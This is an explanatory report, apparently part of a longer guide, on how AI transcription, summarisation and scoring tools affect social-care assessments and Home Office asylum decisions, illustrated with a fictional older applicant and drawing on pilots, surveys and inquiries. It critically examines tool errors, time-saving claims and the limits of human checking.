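AI transcription tools can perform worse for people with some accents, people whose first language isn't English and people with speech impediments, according to academic evidence cited by Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute. He was speaking at a 2026 webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, and transcribed as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* Recordings are also poor in hospital wards and when families shout over one another. An applicant whose speech is slurred after a stroke could therefore need more care than Joan but have their request recorded less accurately.

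The tool then separates the speakers, which engineers call diarisation. It converts short stretches of speech into sets of numbers describing the voice, and groups similar sets together. It has difficulty separating people who talk at once or sound alike, as a mother and daughter may. For example, Joan's daughter might say, "I manage, but I can't keep driving over every weekend." If the tool attributes "I manage" to Joan, the transcript will appear to support Joan's claim that she needs no help. The error also disadvantages the daughter, because carers have their own right to an assessment under the Care Act.

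Even a perfect transcript leaves out tone, silence and anything seen but not mentioned, such as the laundry in the bath. Joan's "I manage" reads the same whether she says it briskly or after looking at the floor for ten seconds.

Next, a language model condenses the transcript, selecting what matters. Bruff's interviewees described a document that mentioned the weather and someone's pets when it should have focused on the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing their child. One social worker called the tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) describes a less visible fault, in which Google's Gemma model played down women's physical and mental problems, compared with men's, when it summarised case notes. A tool with that fault might make Joan sound more capable than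 a man with the same needs, and a social worker could miss this because every sentence in the summary might be true.

In the last step, the tool arranges the summary under a template's headings. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work in Dumfries and Galloway, told the CELCIS webinar that Magic Notes' general meeting template includes small talk about the weather and football, while the formal supervision template leaves it out. The council gave the supplier, Beam, 10 or 20 anonymised examples of good case notes from which to build the council's own template. This gives experienced staff some control over the output, but a template can also obscure what someone said. If its only heading about washing is "Equipment needed", the summary may record Joan's fear of the bath as a request for a grab rail.

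### The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews

The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how AI affects society, published its study of these tools in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed people from 17 councils in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on care law. Bruff reports 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with senior managers and technical experts. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* instead reports 39 social workers, plus the managers.

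Almost all the social workers reported meaningful benefits. Some had halved the time they spent producing documents, and a few were working normal office hours for the first time in years. Others saved two or three minutes at a time. Many also felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to look at a laptop. One used the time she saved to message children about their day at school as well as about the matters the law required her to discuss.

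Even enthusiastic users had found fabricated content. In one case Bruff recounts, a summary recorded signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned. The social worker removed the passage before it reached the council's system. CARE's account, cited earlier, goes further and describes such warnings in official records. It is also unclear whether the speech recogniser invented a sentence or the summary model misread an accurate one. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, also mentions "gibberish" around names among the errors that social workers caught.

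The councils made social workers responsible for finding these errors, but the social workers disagreed about what that involved. Some skimmed the document for two minutes and pasted it into the case system. Others went through it line by line, sometimes for hours, and saved no time. Nobody thought errors were getting through in their own work, but people worried about errors they saw in colleagues' records. Some were probably too confident about their own checks.

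Organisations also disagreed about when to use the tools. Some councils had banned them in statutory work, while others wanted to use them wherever they could. Some police forces had banned the tools from meetings with social workers and children because they doubted their accuracy. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the institute's conclusion that the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented".

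Interviews are good for discovering what kinds of error occur and how people deal with them, but they can't show how often the errors occur, and 39 people are too few to represent the profession. The researchers interviewed users, who are probably keener on the tools than colleagues who tried them and gave up. They relied on social workers' memories of their own checks, and they didn't compare AI notes with handwritten ones or interview the people the notes described. The last interviews were also more than a year ago, and better models may have made false passages rarer since then. That would help Joan, but it could also tempt more people into the two-minute check.

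The disagreement about proper use may now narrow. On 20 November 2026 the government published national guidance for England, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), with a short guide for practitioners. The guidance is non-statutory, and the government describes it as a foundation for further advice.

### Time savings and who benefits

In a pilot in Swindon, an AI tool cut social workers' administrative time by 63%, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The time needed to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation went from 90 minutes to 30.

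The department gives no sample size or method, and doesn't say whether the 1.5 hours include checking. A fall from 4 hours to 1.5 is a 62.5% reduction, so the headline 63% may just restate the saving on writing up. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) attributes the same 63% to a trial in Sandwell, so either two councils got the same result or someone has confused them.

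The shorter conversation is harder to interpret. Some of Morgan's staff said that writing notes by hand took up 30% to 40% of certain complex meetings. At that rate, recording a 90-minute assessment would save at most 36 minutes and leave 54. Swindon's average was 30 minutes, so its social workers may also have been asking or listening less. Meers and colleagues cite medical trials in which such tools reduced paperwork without changing the time spent with patients. Half an hour may be plenty for a simple case, but Joan might need twenty minutes before she stops insisting that she can cope.

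Dumfries and Galloway reports savings of up to nine hours a week in its pilot. Morgan had found that children's social workers there worked nine hours a week more than they were paid for and spent a third of their time on administration. The council has trained 1,100 staff, but only about 300 use the tool regularly. These regular users chose to use it, so they may save more time than the others would. Morgan plans to repeat the working-time study after a full year, which should provide better evidence than the pilot.

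Meers and colleagues cite an estimate that social workers spend at least 68% of their time working with text, and Parker writes that they spend only about 20% of the week face to face with the people they help. If a council saves some of the time spent on writing, it has to decide how to use it. One council in the Ada Lovelace study bought a tool to reduce its backlog, and its social workers handled many more cases but still worked long hours. Another council wanted to improve work-life balance, and its staff enjoyed going home at five. Some junior managers set weekly targets for the number of people each social worker should see.

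Morgan refuses to use the time saved to give social workers more cases. Parker wants councils to protect some of it for checking. This seems essential, because two-minute checks are almost inevitable if a council fills every saved hour with another visit.

### Note-writing as part of judgement

Some of the writing these tools remove may have been useful. Meers and colleagues describe writing as central to social work and part of forming a professional judgement. A social worker who starts from a blank page has to decide what Joan's case is about. Halfway through writing "manages own washing", she may remember the laundry, realise the two don't fit, and ring Joan to ask when she last used the bath.

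People reviewing a finished draft can easily check whether each sentence is right, but they find it much harder to notice what is missing. Bruff points out that nobody yet understands what will happen when a whole profession moves from writing records to checking generated ones.

Morgan replies that he wrote long, detailed notes as a newly qualified social worker, but that they became shorter as he gained experience and had less time. Parker suggests that AI notes, used responsibly, may be at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own. A tired person writing up three visits from memory also leaves things out, and may put one client's remark in another's file.

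In a small South Korean trial described in *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave four social workers an AI notetaker called Care Fish for two weeks of home visits to older people. The social workers reported that it brought up information they had missed during the interviews. But Joung and colleagues stress that these records help determine who is eligible for care and whose needs the welfare system recognises, so control over their wording matters.

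Parker presents the comparison with a tired worker's notes only as a possibility. To test it, a council could record some visits with permission, ask social workers to write their own notes before seeing the AI version, and have other staff compare both with the recording. A second social worker at the visit could list what the recording missed. If the AI notes contained more of what people said but fewer of the social worker's observations and doubts, the council would know that social workers should keep writing those observations and doubts themselves.

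Staff can already combine the two methods. Some social workers in the Ada Lovelace study dictated notes to the tool in their cars on the way to or from a visit, sometimes because the person hadn't wanted to be recorded. A social worker who dictates still has to choose the words, and can mention the laundry. Where the tool has recorded the interview itself, before opening the draft she could write a few lines about what she saw, what she thinks Joan needs and what still puzzles her.

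### Carers' views on fairness

Meers and colleagues tested what the people being interviewed might think. They recruited 1,127 carers in England through Prolific, an online survey panel, and excluded 25 who failed an attention check. The remaining 1,102 read about Alex, a fictional person with mobility problems, whom a social worker visits at home for an hour. Alex is nervous and at one point becomes tearful.

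The researchers randomly assigned each carer to one of three versions of the visit. In the first, the social worker types notes on a laptop and reviews them afterwards. In the second, the laptop records the conversation, AI summarises it, and the social worker checks and corrects the summary. In the third, the social worker uses the AI summary without checking it against the recording. In every version, the social worker then decides what Alex needs. The carers rated nine statements about how fair the process was.

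The table shows net agreement, the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed. A negative figure means more people disagreed than agreed.

| The process... | Human notes | Checked AI notes | Unchecked AI notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Alex express themselves | 72.7% | 64.5% | 52.0% |
| Gave enough information for a fair decision | 38.6% | 42.9% | −14.2% |
| Kept Alex's information private | 52.5% | 15.3% | −2.8% |
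| Dealt with Alex as a human being and not as a file | 52.8% | 27.3% | −17.2% |
| Aimed to understand Alex's situation fully | 56.8% | 44.7% | −4.1% |
| Gave Alex enough control | 18.1% | 5.6% | −43.7% |
| Asked for no more personal detail than it needed | 18.4% | 8.5% | 15.0% |
| Was transparent | 35.4% | 41.1% | −20.0% |
| Was impartial | 48.8% | 45.0% | 10.7% |

Carers disliked unchecked AI notes. Their ratings of whether there was enough information for a fair decision averaged 3.66 for human notes, 3.69 for checked AI notes and 2.86 for unchecked AI notes, on a scale with a midpoint of 3. The small difference between the first two wasn't statistically significant, although Meers described it as significant at the webinar. The version that carers read accounted for about 9% of the variation in their answers to this question. That is a substantial effect for a change of a few sentences,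 but most of the variation came from differences between the carers themselves.

The carers rated checked AI notes about as highly as human ones on six of the nine statements. Checked AI notes scored lower on treating Alex as a person, on collecting only the minimum information, and on privacy, where they averaged 3.38 against 3.96 for human notes. The lower privacy rating makes sense, because a social worker who corrects a summary doesn't make the recording less intrusive.

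The experiment measured perceived fairness, not accuracy. The carers never saw any notes, so they couldn't judge their accuracy. An unchecked summary could in principle be more accurate than a social worker's typing and still get the same poor ratings. The second version also described the social worker reviewing the summary to make sure it was accurate, and carers may have pictured something more careful than a two-minute skim. A council that promises a check may therefore gain people's trust before it has any evidence that the check works.

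The sample was not representative, as Meers and colleagues acknowledge. About half the carers looked after someone who had been through a needs assessment, but only 10% had been through one themselves. The oldest participant was 78, five years younger than Joan. Meers told the webinar that strong resistance to the technology came mostly from older participants, so the results may overstate how comfortable people Joan's age would be with it.

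The carers wrote nearly 46,000 words of comments at the end of the survey. Some welcomed the tools, some accepted them as inevitable in an overstretched service, and others rejected them in social care, which they saw as depending on human contact. Many of those open to the technology wanted a human check, clear consent and a chance for the person to correct the summary, and even the most enthusiastic didn't ask for the social worker to be removed.

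### Choices before, during and after the visit

A social worker first has to decide whether to record at all. Recording works better in Joan's quiet kitchen than on a hospital ward, and it is more useful for a long assessment than for a ten-minute visit to see whether a bath seat fits. Some people may find any recording distressing. Social workers told Bruff that they wouldn't use the tools with someone who had paranoia or schizophrenia. The British Association of Social Workers' *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026) reports that others mentioned people with bad experiences of police interviews. If the council expects to use the record in court, it should also find out whether the other agencies involved accept AI notes.

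The social worker then has to choose how to ask Joan. Morgan describes the tool as a Dictaphone with a typist built in, which almost anyone of Joan's age would understand. Meers likes the comparison as long as the tool only records and types. But a summary tool also selects which parts of a conversation go in the notes, which a typist doesn't normally do. The social worker could tell Joan that a computer will write a first draft, which the social worker will correct herself, and that she is happy to take notes with a pen instead.

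Agreement means less in some circumstances. In a crisis, there may be no time to discuss software, and a person with cognitive difficulties may not understand the explanation. Morgan noticed that the refusals in Dumfries and Galloway came from parents and carers, never from children, and thinks children may go along with recording because adults have more power. When the council records planning meetings in its offices, it tells people it is doing so but relies on its public duties rather than their consent. Joan is in her own home, where the social worker can more easily offer her a real choice.

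Staff in Dumfries and Galloway tell people that they can ask to stop the recording partway through. Joan may not want to interrupt, so the social worker should offer to stop it if Joan becomes upset or lowers her voice. Pausing also avoids recording a long silence, such as when Joan spends five minutes upstairs looking for her tablets, which the software may fill with invented speech. The social worker should note when and why she stopped the recording, then write up the missing part herself, so that the officer doesn't mistake the AI summary for an account of the whole visit.

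After the visit, the social worker has to choose between a transcript and a summary. Some of the Ada Lovelace interviewees used the tools only for transcription. A transcript preserves Joan's own words, and Morgan values being able to ask the tool for exactly what somebody said on a subject. But it also preserves everything Joan said about her neighbour. At 150 words a minute, forty minutes of conversation comes to about 6,000 words, which would take roughly 25 minutes to read, so nobody could compare a summary with the full transcript in two minutes. For most visits, a short summary with the person's exact words on the important points would be more useful to the officer, provided the social worker can consult the transcript while checking the summary.

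Some parts of the summary need extra attention, starting with names, since Morgan calls a misspelt name on a formal record "a cardinal sin". An added or missing "not" can reverse Joan's meaning, and so can a remark attributed to the wrong speaker. The social worker should check anything alarming, such as a mention of suicide, against the recording, because the transcript may contain the same mistake as the summary. She then has to add what the phone couldn't record, including the laundry and the pause before "I manage".

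She should do this on the same day if possible, while she still remembers the visit. Some tools delete the audio after 30 days by default, according to Lefley, while Dumfries and Galloway keeps it for up to 90 days. Staff at Morgan's council copy the finished note into the case system themselves, and Morgan would stop using the tool if it did this automatically. Other councils are considering automatic transfer, which would save a minute or two per visit but remove the last step where someone has to handle the note before it becomes part of Joan's record.

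Joan should have a chance to read it too, as many of the carers suggested. She can spot mistakes that nobody else would, such as the wrong date for her fall or a remark that her daughter made. She may also cross out "afraid of the bath" and write "manages", because she is proud and doesn't like seeing it in print. The social worker shouldn't simply accept or ignore that change. She can record what Joan said at the table, what Joan wrote afterwards and what she herself saw in the bathroom, so the officer knows that the accounts differ.

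## Summarising case files and drafting letters

The social worker's finished note joins the hospital letter and the other papers in Joan's file. The officer who will set her number of mornings has many other files to get through, so the council provides a summary tool. It might write:

> Mrs Marsh, 83, lives alone and washes herself at the sink. Her daughter helps at weekends. She has asked for seven mornings of care.

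Or it might write:

> Mrs Marsh, 83, fell in March and has been afraid to use her bath since. Her daughter drives two hours each way to help at weekends. She has asked for seven mornings of care.

Every statement in both versions is true. An officer who read only the first would probably consider three mornings generous, while one who read only the second might wonder whether they were enough. Either officer could sign the decision in good faith after considering everything in the version they read.

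An officer checking a summary, like a social worker checking her notes, will find an omission harder to spot than a false statement. Better models can make false statements rarer, but any summary leaves something out, and what it should keep depends on the decision being made. An officer deciding whether to pay for a bath seat needs different facts from one deciding on help in the mornings.

Summaries can also hide where a fact came from. Joan said she manages, and the social worker saw laundry in the bath. If the tool merges these into "manages washing with some difficulty", the officer won't see the disagreement that the social worker carefully recorded.

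The officer can still open the file, but usually reads the summary first. The summary gives the officer an idea of what the case is about, and later details may then look important or trivial depending on whether they fit that idea. The UK Home Office has published some evidence on how much this changes real decisions.

### The Home Office asylum tools

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, decides whether asylum seekers are refugees. A caseworker interviews the applicant, compares the account with what the department knows about the country, and decides whether the person has a well-founded fear of persecution. Interview transcripts can run to 50 pages or more, and small details affect whether the caseworker believes the applicant. Suppose a man gives two dates for his arrest and explains, twenty pages later, that one comes from a different calendar. A summary that kept the dates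 but dropped the explanation would make him look like a liar.

Caseworkers have two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the interview transcript. Asylum Policy Search is a chat assistant that finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in particular countries. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), by the digital rights campaign group Open Rights Group, points out that these notes are already summaries, so the search tool produces "summaries of summaries". The group identifies the model behind both tools as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024 and is well behind current models.

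The Home Office tested the tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Each pilot compared staff who had the tool with colleagues who didn't.

| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May to June, then September to October | October to December |
| Staff with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Staff without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
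| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses | 26 (43%), then 6 (13%) | 39 (78%) |
| Follow-up interviews | 11 | 10 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes was a 32% saving, which implies that staff spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without the tool and 49 with it. The search tool saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while the caseworker was writing the decision, or 37 in total. According to EIN's *Home Office expand AI use asylum decision making after promising pilot results*, the government promised savings of "up to an hour per case" in its press release announcing a wider rollout. The average savings of 23 and 37 minutes do add up to an hour, but they came from different offices, and staff logged their own cases.

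Technical specialists reviewed each interview summary before any caseworker saw it. They withdrew 9% of the summaries as inaccurate or incomplete, and staff handled those cases in the usual way. Even after this screening, 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the first survey, it represents about six people. The department excluded the second survey because only six people answered it.

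Most of the 26 respondents liked the tool. It helped 77% to understand a case quickly, and 65% wanted to keep it, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. For the search tool, 79% were confident that its answers reflected the country notes accurately and 5%, or two people, were not. This 5% measures something different from the 9% that critics often quote beside it. Specialists produced the 9% by comparing the interview summaries with a standard, whereas the 5% comes from users reporting their own confidence, and users can be confident in a wrong answer.

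### The finding on decision quality

Reviewers scored a sample of decisions from each group with Calibre, the department's quality assurance system. Similar proportions passed with and without the tools, and the reviewers blamed none of the failures on the interview summaries. The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse.

For the interview tool, this finding applies only to screened summaries. A specialist reviewed all the tool's output first, and caseworkers never saw the faulty 9%. The pilot therefore tested the software combined with specialist review, and its results don't show what happens when a caseworker receives a bad summary.

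The pilot was also too small to detect a moderate effect. The Home Office doesn't report how many decisions the reviewers scored. Even if they had scored all 429 logged cases in the interview pilot, and about 60% would normally pass, the two groups' pass rates would have had to differ by roughly 11 percentage points to confidently rule out chance. A fall from 60% to 52% could easily have gone unnoticed, although it would mean 80 more poor decisions in every thousand.

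Calibre scores may not be a reliable measure either. Tuckett (2026), the government's independent inspector of borders and immigration, reported in *An inspection of asylum casework* that no main decision-making unit was meeting its target of 75% of decisions in the top two grades. His inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions reached those grades in the year to October 2025, while the Home Office calculated 62%, and they couldn't reconcile the figures. When senior caseworkers checked how technical specialists had assessed decisions, only 38% of the results were satisfactory. The inspection covered a later period than the pilots, so scoring may have been better in 2024, but there is no sign that it was.

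The Home Office also asked users whether the interview summaries had influenced their decisions, and nobody interviewed thought so. But people are bad at noticing this kind of influence. Joan's summary, for example, never mentioned a fear of the bath, and her officer wouldn't know if that omission had affected the decision.

The evaluation acknowledges most of these limits. It describes the pilots as small, warns that the offices weren't representative, and recommends a full evaluation after deployment. Even a small sample would probably have shown a drastic fall in quality, so the result offers some reassurance about screened summaries, but much less about the service that followed.

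### The rollout and the checks since

All asylum caseworkers had the search tool by July 2025. Accounts conflict on when the interview tool arrived, because Open Rights Group's briefing gave January 2026 as the planned date and later documents repeated it. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, settled the question in written answers to Parliament. He said in *Asylum* (Norris, 2026) that the tool was still not in operational use on 20 April 2026, and eight days later that it had become operational as of 27 April.

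Specialists no longer screen every summary. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that they sampled 203 between April and July, and that 22% failed. They gave 56 summaries a second review, and 30 of those failed again, or about 15% of the original sample. Open Rights Group compares both figures with the 9% in the pilot and concludes that the tool is doing worse.

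That comparison is shaky because the tests differ. In the pilot, missing information was enough to have a summary withdrawn. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a description of the newer test that the department released under freedom of information law. A summary now fails if specialists find it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for that alone doesn't fail a summary. A specialist might still judge a summary with a serious omission useless, but smaller omissions could pass. The newer test may therefore be stricter than the pilot's in one respect and more lenient in another.

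Open Rights Group also complains that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, or 203 of about 70,000. The group estimated the total from the average monthly caseload because the department hasn't disclosed the real number. If the department chose the 203 at random, they are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points. The more serious problem is that nearly all the other summaries, including the faulty ones, went to caseworkers unscreened.

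Caseworkers can report faults to an inbox, which received seven reports in four months. If even 10,000 summaries had gone out in that time, a 15% failure rate would mean 1,500 faulty ones. Either caseworkers aren't noticing most of the faults, or they notice them and don't report them.

The Home Office's main answer is that staff don't depend on the summary. Norris told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document submitted. Illingworth doubts this, arguing that the summary saves 23 minutes only by replacing time spent reading the transcript. That goes too far, because users still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, and a reader who already knows the outline of a story can get through it faster. But the average would look the same if some caseworkers read everything while others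 skimmed.

Caseworkers are also under pressure to work quickly. In Tuckett's survey, 84% of decision-makers believed that senior managers put quantity before quality. The department raised its productivity targets in July 2025, and staff typically left the job after about 11 months. Caseworkers can more easily follow a rule that everyone must read 50 pages when their targets allow time for it.

Caseworkers who are required to read the transcript are not necessarily required to compare it with the summary. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, object that no such duty exists, so the quality of the check depends on the individual. The search tool had no standard operating procedure either, although Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, replied that staff had received comprehensive training on it.

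Open Rights Group found that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. The tools may not have caused this, since the backlog had already shrunk a great deal by then and high staff turnover can slow any office. But the figures don't show the promised speed-up.

### The legal opinion and the applicants

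In March 2026 Open Rights Group published *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. Their argument starts from the caseworker's duty to consider every fact that matters to the claim. Both tools write new text instead of pointing to passages in the original, so they may leave out something crucial.

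A caseworker who relies on such a summary instead of the full evidence may fail to consider relevant evidence. If the summary is wrong, the decision may rest on a mistake of fact. Either fault can make a decision unlawful. The barristers also argue that, because the stakes are high, the department has a heavier duty to inquire into its own tools, including their accuracy, their effect on decisions and whether something other than AI would have worked.

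Their remaining argument concerns fairness to the applicant. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes their view that applicants have a common law right to know that AI is being used and how, and to receive its output. They think this applies most strongly to interview summaries, because applicants are best placed to correct summaries of their own interviews.

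The opinion isn't a ruling, and a group that campaigns against the tools paid for it. The barristers worked from public documents, and in March they could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. Norris did at least state in an April answer that they must. If caseworkers do read everything, the arguments about ignored evidence and mistakes of fact are much weaker.

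The fairness argument is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on how many summaries are faulty. The summaries differ from a caseworker's private notes, which the Home Office could point out also shape the decision, though nobody expects to see them. A caseworker makes notes after hearing or reading the evidence but gets the summary before going through the transcript, and the same tool writes one for every applicant. Showing the summary to the applicant would also take little work, although somebody would have to translate it and deal with the corrections.

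Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they still can't see the summary of it. According to Illingworth, Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, wrote in August that applicants are "not specifically told AI has been used". Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reports that by October neither tool was on the government's public register of algorithms, and the department had no plans for an independent audit.

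In another minister's answer, *Asylum*, Tapp (2026) promised in April to publish the equality assessments in due course, but made no commitment about the data protection ones. Tuckett's office, which is planning next year's inspections, has since asked Open Rights Group for more information about the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The office has not confirmed that it will inspect the tools.

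A council could avoid this dispute with Joan by sending her the summary with the assessment. She would see at once that the summary left out the bath, but she might be too proud to complain.

### How many hours a summary saves

The time saved over a number of cases, N, depends on the minutes saved per case, s, and the minutes of extra checking per case, c:

hours saved = N × (s − c) / 60

At the Home Office's figure of 23 minutes saved per case, AI summaries would save about 383 hours over 1,000 cases if staff did no extra checking. Spending 15 minutes checking each summary would take 250 hours and reduce the saving to about 133 hours.

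| Extra checking per summary | Hours saved over 1,000 cases |
|---|---|
| None | 383 |
| 5 minutes | 300 |
| 15 minutes | 133 |
| 23 minutes | 0 |
| 30 minutes | −117 |

The 23-minute saving already accounts for any checking caseworkers did during the pilot, but not for the specialists' time. The Home Office doesn't report how long the specialists spent on each summary, so nobody outside the department can calculate the net saving. If they spent 15 minutes, the department would have saved about a third of the reported time.

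At the pilot's fault rate, 90 of the 1,000 summaries would be faulty. A 15-minute check can confirm names and dates and compare a few important passages, but it can't cover a transcript that takes over an hour to read, so some of these would get through. If 27 of them each led to five hours of extra work on a complaint or appeal, they would use up the remaining 133 hours. The department would then have gained no time, and 27 people would have had a worse decision or a longer wait.

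These figures are rough, and a model that produced fewer faults would improve them. The saving might also be larger for staff who return to a case after several weeks and only need a reminder. But a manager who quotes the 383 hours without deducting the time spent on checks overstates the saving.

### References back to the source

Checking a summary is quicker when each statement links to the page that supports it. In the Home Office pilot, the designers left references out of the interview summaries to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers told the evaluators that this was why they saved little time. The search tool did supply references, and for 82% of queries users found the information and references sufficient.

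The sentence "washes herself at the sink" could link to the paragraph where the social worker recorded it. With one click, Joan's officer would also see the details about the laundry and the fear of the bath, and would see that the claim came from Joan and not from the hospital.

References help officers catch false statements more than omissions, because a fact missing from the summary has no link to follow. A supplier could also list the passages in the file that the summary doesn't use. The officer would have to scan some irrelevant material, but might notice what the tool had left out.

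A reference can be false. The Home Office refused asylum to a Moroccan woman who had fled forced child marriage and years of abuse. It cited a July 2021 country policy note as evidence that Morocco could protect her. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited* reports that the Upper Tribunal judge found that nobody could locate such a note. AI is suspected of inventing it, but nobody has confirmed this, and a caseworker can also misremember a title. In either case, ordinary software could have caught the error by checking the reference against the department's list of notes. A person would still need to read a genuine note to judge whether it supported the refusal.

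### Letters and the reasons in them

The officer has now approved three mornings, and Joan needs a letter. The number of mornings, the start date and the deadline for an appeal should go straight from the case system into fixed fields in a template. A model that writes these details anew each time can get them wrong, and Joan would have no way of knowing. Someone must still read the finished letter, because in Pintarich's case the Australian tax official never read the one that was sent.

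A language model is more useful for the sentences between those fields. It can replace "unable to achieve specified outcomes" with "you can't wash properly without help", or write it in Punjabi for another applicant. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's drafts, whereas an officer with forty letters to send may write curtly by the end of the afternoon.

A model given only the file and the result may explain the decision with a reason that nobody at the council held. It might write, "We have agreed three mornings because you are able to wash at the sink and have regular support from your family." This is polite and believable, but the officer may never have considered the sink, and may have chosen three mornings because a bath seat was on order and the council would look again in six weeks.

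Joan would then appeal against the wrong reason. Her daughter might spend a fortnight collecting evidence about washing at a sink, when a phone call to say that the bath seat hadn't arrived could have changed the decision. The false reason could also mislead the officer at the next review, who would read the letter and assume that a colleague had examined how Joan washes. Even where no law requires reasons, a made-up explanation is worse than a short one.

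An officer who has already written down the reasons, as suggested earlier, can easily tell whether the model has expressed them clearly. If the model writes first, the officer has to judge whether a fluent paragraph sounds acceptable, and it usually will. The model could write an equally convincing paragraph for seven mornings. An officer who doubts this can ask for both versions and compare them.

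Nevada chose a riskier order in 2024, when it agreed to have a Google system analyse hearings on unemployment benefit appeals and recommend a ruling, which a human referee would then review. The referee can reject the recommendation, but starts with a proposed ruling and the argument for it already on the screen. Referees could reduce this problem by noting a provisional view after the hearing, before opening the draft.

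Once the officer has written the reasons, AI can help test them. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that UK immigration judges have received training on a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot, which can comment on how fully a decision deals with the evidence and submissions. Barristers and AI experts quoted there worry about judges using such tools to draft rulings, but looking for gaps in a draft seems less dangerous than writing one. If the tool flagged that the reasons in Joan's case didn't mention her fear of the bath, the officer could reconsider the decision or explain why her fear made no difference. A false alarm would waste a minute or two. The officer shouldn't let the tool fill the gap, because that would add another reason nobody had held.

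### AI errors in official documents

The best-known confirmed British case involves the police. In January 2026 the chief constable of West Midlands Police, Craig Guildford, admitted to MPs that Microsoft Copilot had produced a reference to a football match between West Ham and Maccabi Tel Aviv that never took place. The force had included the reference in intelligence supporting a ban on Maccabi supporters at a game against Aston Villa in Birmingham. Guildford had earlier told the same MPs that the mistake came from a Google search.

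The invented match was one item among several, so the decision might have been the same without it. But anyone who had looked up the fixture would have found that it didn't exist. Guildford's first answer also suggests that the force had no reliable record of where its intelligence came from, which made the mistake harder to explain.

ChatGPT's error about the doll in the Victorian child protection report was more dangerous than inventing a football match. The doll was real, so only someone who knew what the father had used it for could tell that the sentence was wrong.

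Confirmed cases are probably a biased sample. People discover an invented match or a missing policy note by searching for it and finding nothing. A letter that left out the best fact in Joan's favour would look like any other letter, and if she didn't appeal, nobody would count it as an error.

Organisations also don't always know when AI wrote something. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people involved in public sector AI in the UK, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. Several described council staff secretly using ChatGPT, sometimes with sensitive case notes. One estimated that a council had more than a thousand users a month. Seventeen interviews can't establish how common this is, but they are consistent with what the Victorian regulator found in its logs. If a council doesn't know which letters involved AI, it can't check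 them when a fault is found.

Errors in official documents also spread. If Joan's letter wrongly stated that the council had fitted a bath seat, a copy would go into her file, and the next summary might repeat the false claim with a genuine link to the council's own letter. When someone finds such a mistake, the council should correct every document that copied it and ask the officer whether the decision relied on it.

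## Using scores and classifications, and allowing staff to override them

An officer read the summary of Joan's case and chose three mornings. A scoring tool could have produced that number before anyone opened the file, and the council would then have had to decide how much weight to give it.

### Information, default or binding result

If the score is only information, the officer learns that people with Joan's recorded facts usually get three mornings, then forms their own view. This suits decisions in which important facts, such as the laundry in the bath, often go unrecorded. But it does little to reduce disagreement between officers, because a strict officer and a generous one can read the same score and still decide as they did before.

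If the score is a default, three mornings takes effect unless the officer changes it. Ordinary cases go through quickly, and the council gets a record of every change. The officer's freedom to change the default depends more on practical details than on the written policy. If accepting it takes one click, but changing it takes a form, a manager's signature and an awkward conversation, few officers will change it.

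A binding score gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded facts, regardless of which officer handles the case or how hard relatives press. It makes spending easier to forecast and protects staff from pressure, since they can't grant more than the score allows. But when the form leaves out something important, nobody can correct the result.

Assessors still have discretion under a binding score, because they fill in the form. An assessor who thinks Joan needs more help can answer a borderline question about washing in the way that shows greater need, much as the Boston housing officials Lipsky described told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Joan might then get less help with a scrupulous assessor than with one who adjusts the answers. Australia has used a binding score for home care nationally since November 2025, and the results have been controversial.

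### How the Australian tool works

The Australian government funds home care for older people through a programme called Support at Home. An assessor visits or phones the applicant and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports evidence given to a Senate inquiry in April 2026 that a complex assessment can take three hours and that about 24% take place by phone. One algorithm then assigns a classification, which determines the person's funding, and another assigns a priority category, which affects the wait. An official called an assessment delegate formally makes the decision.

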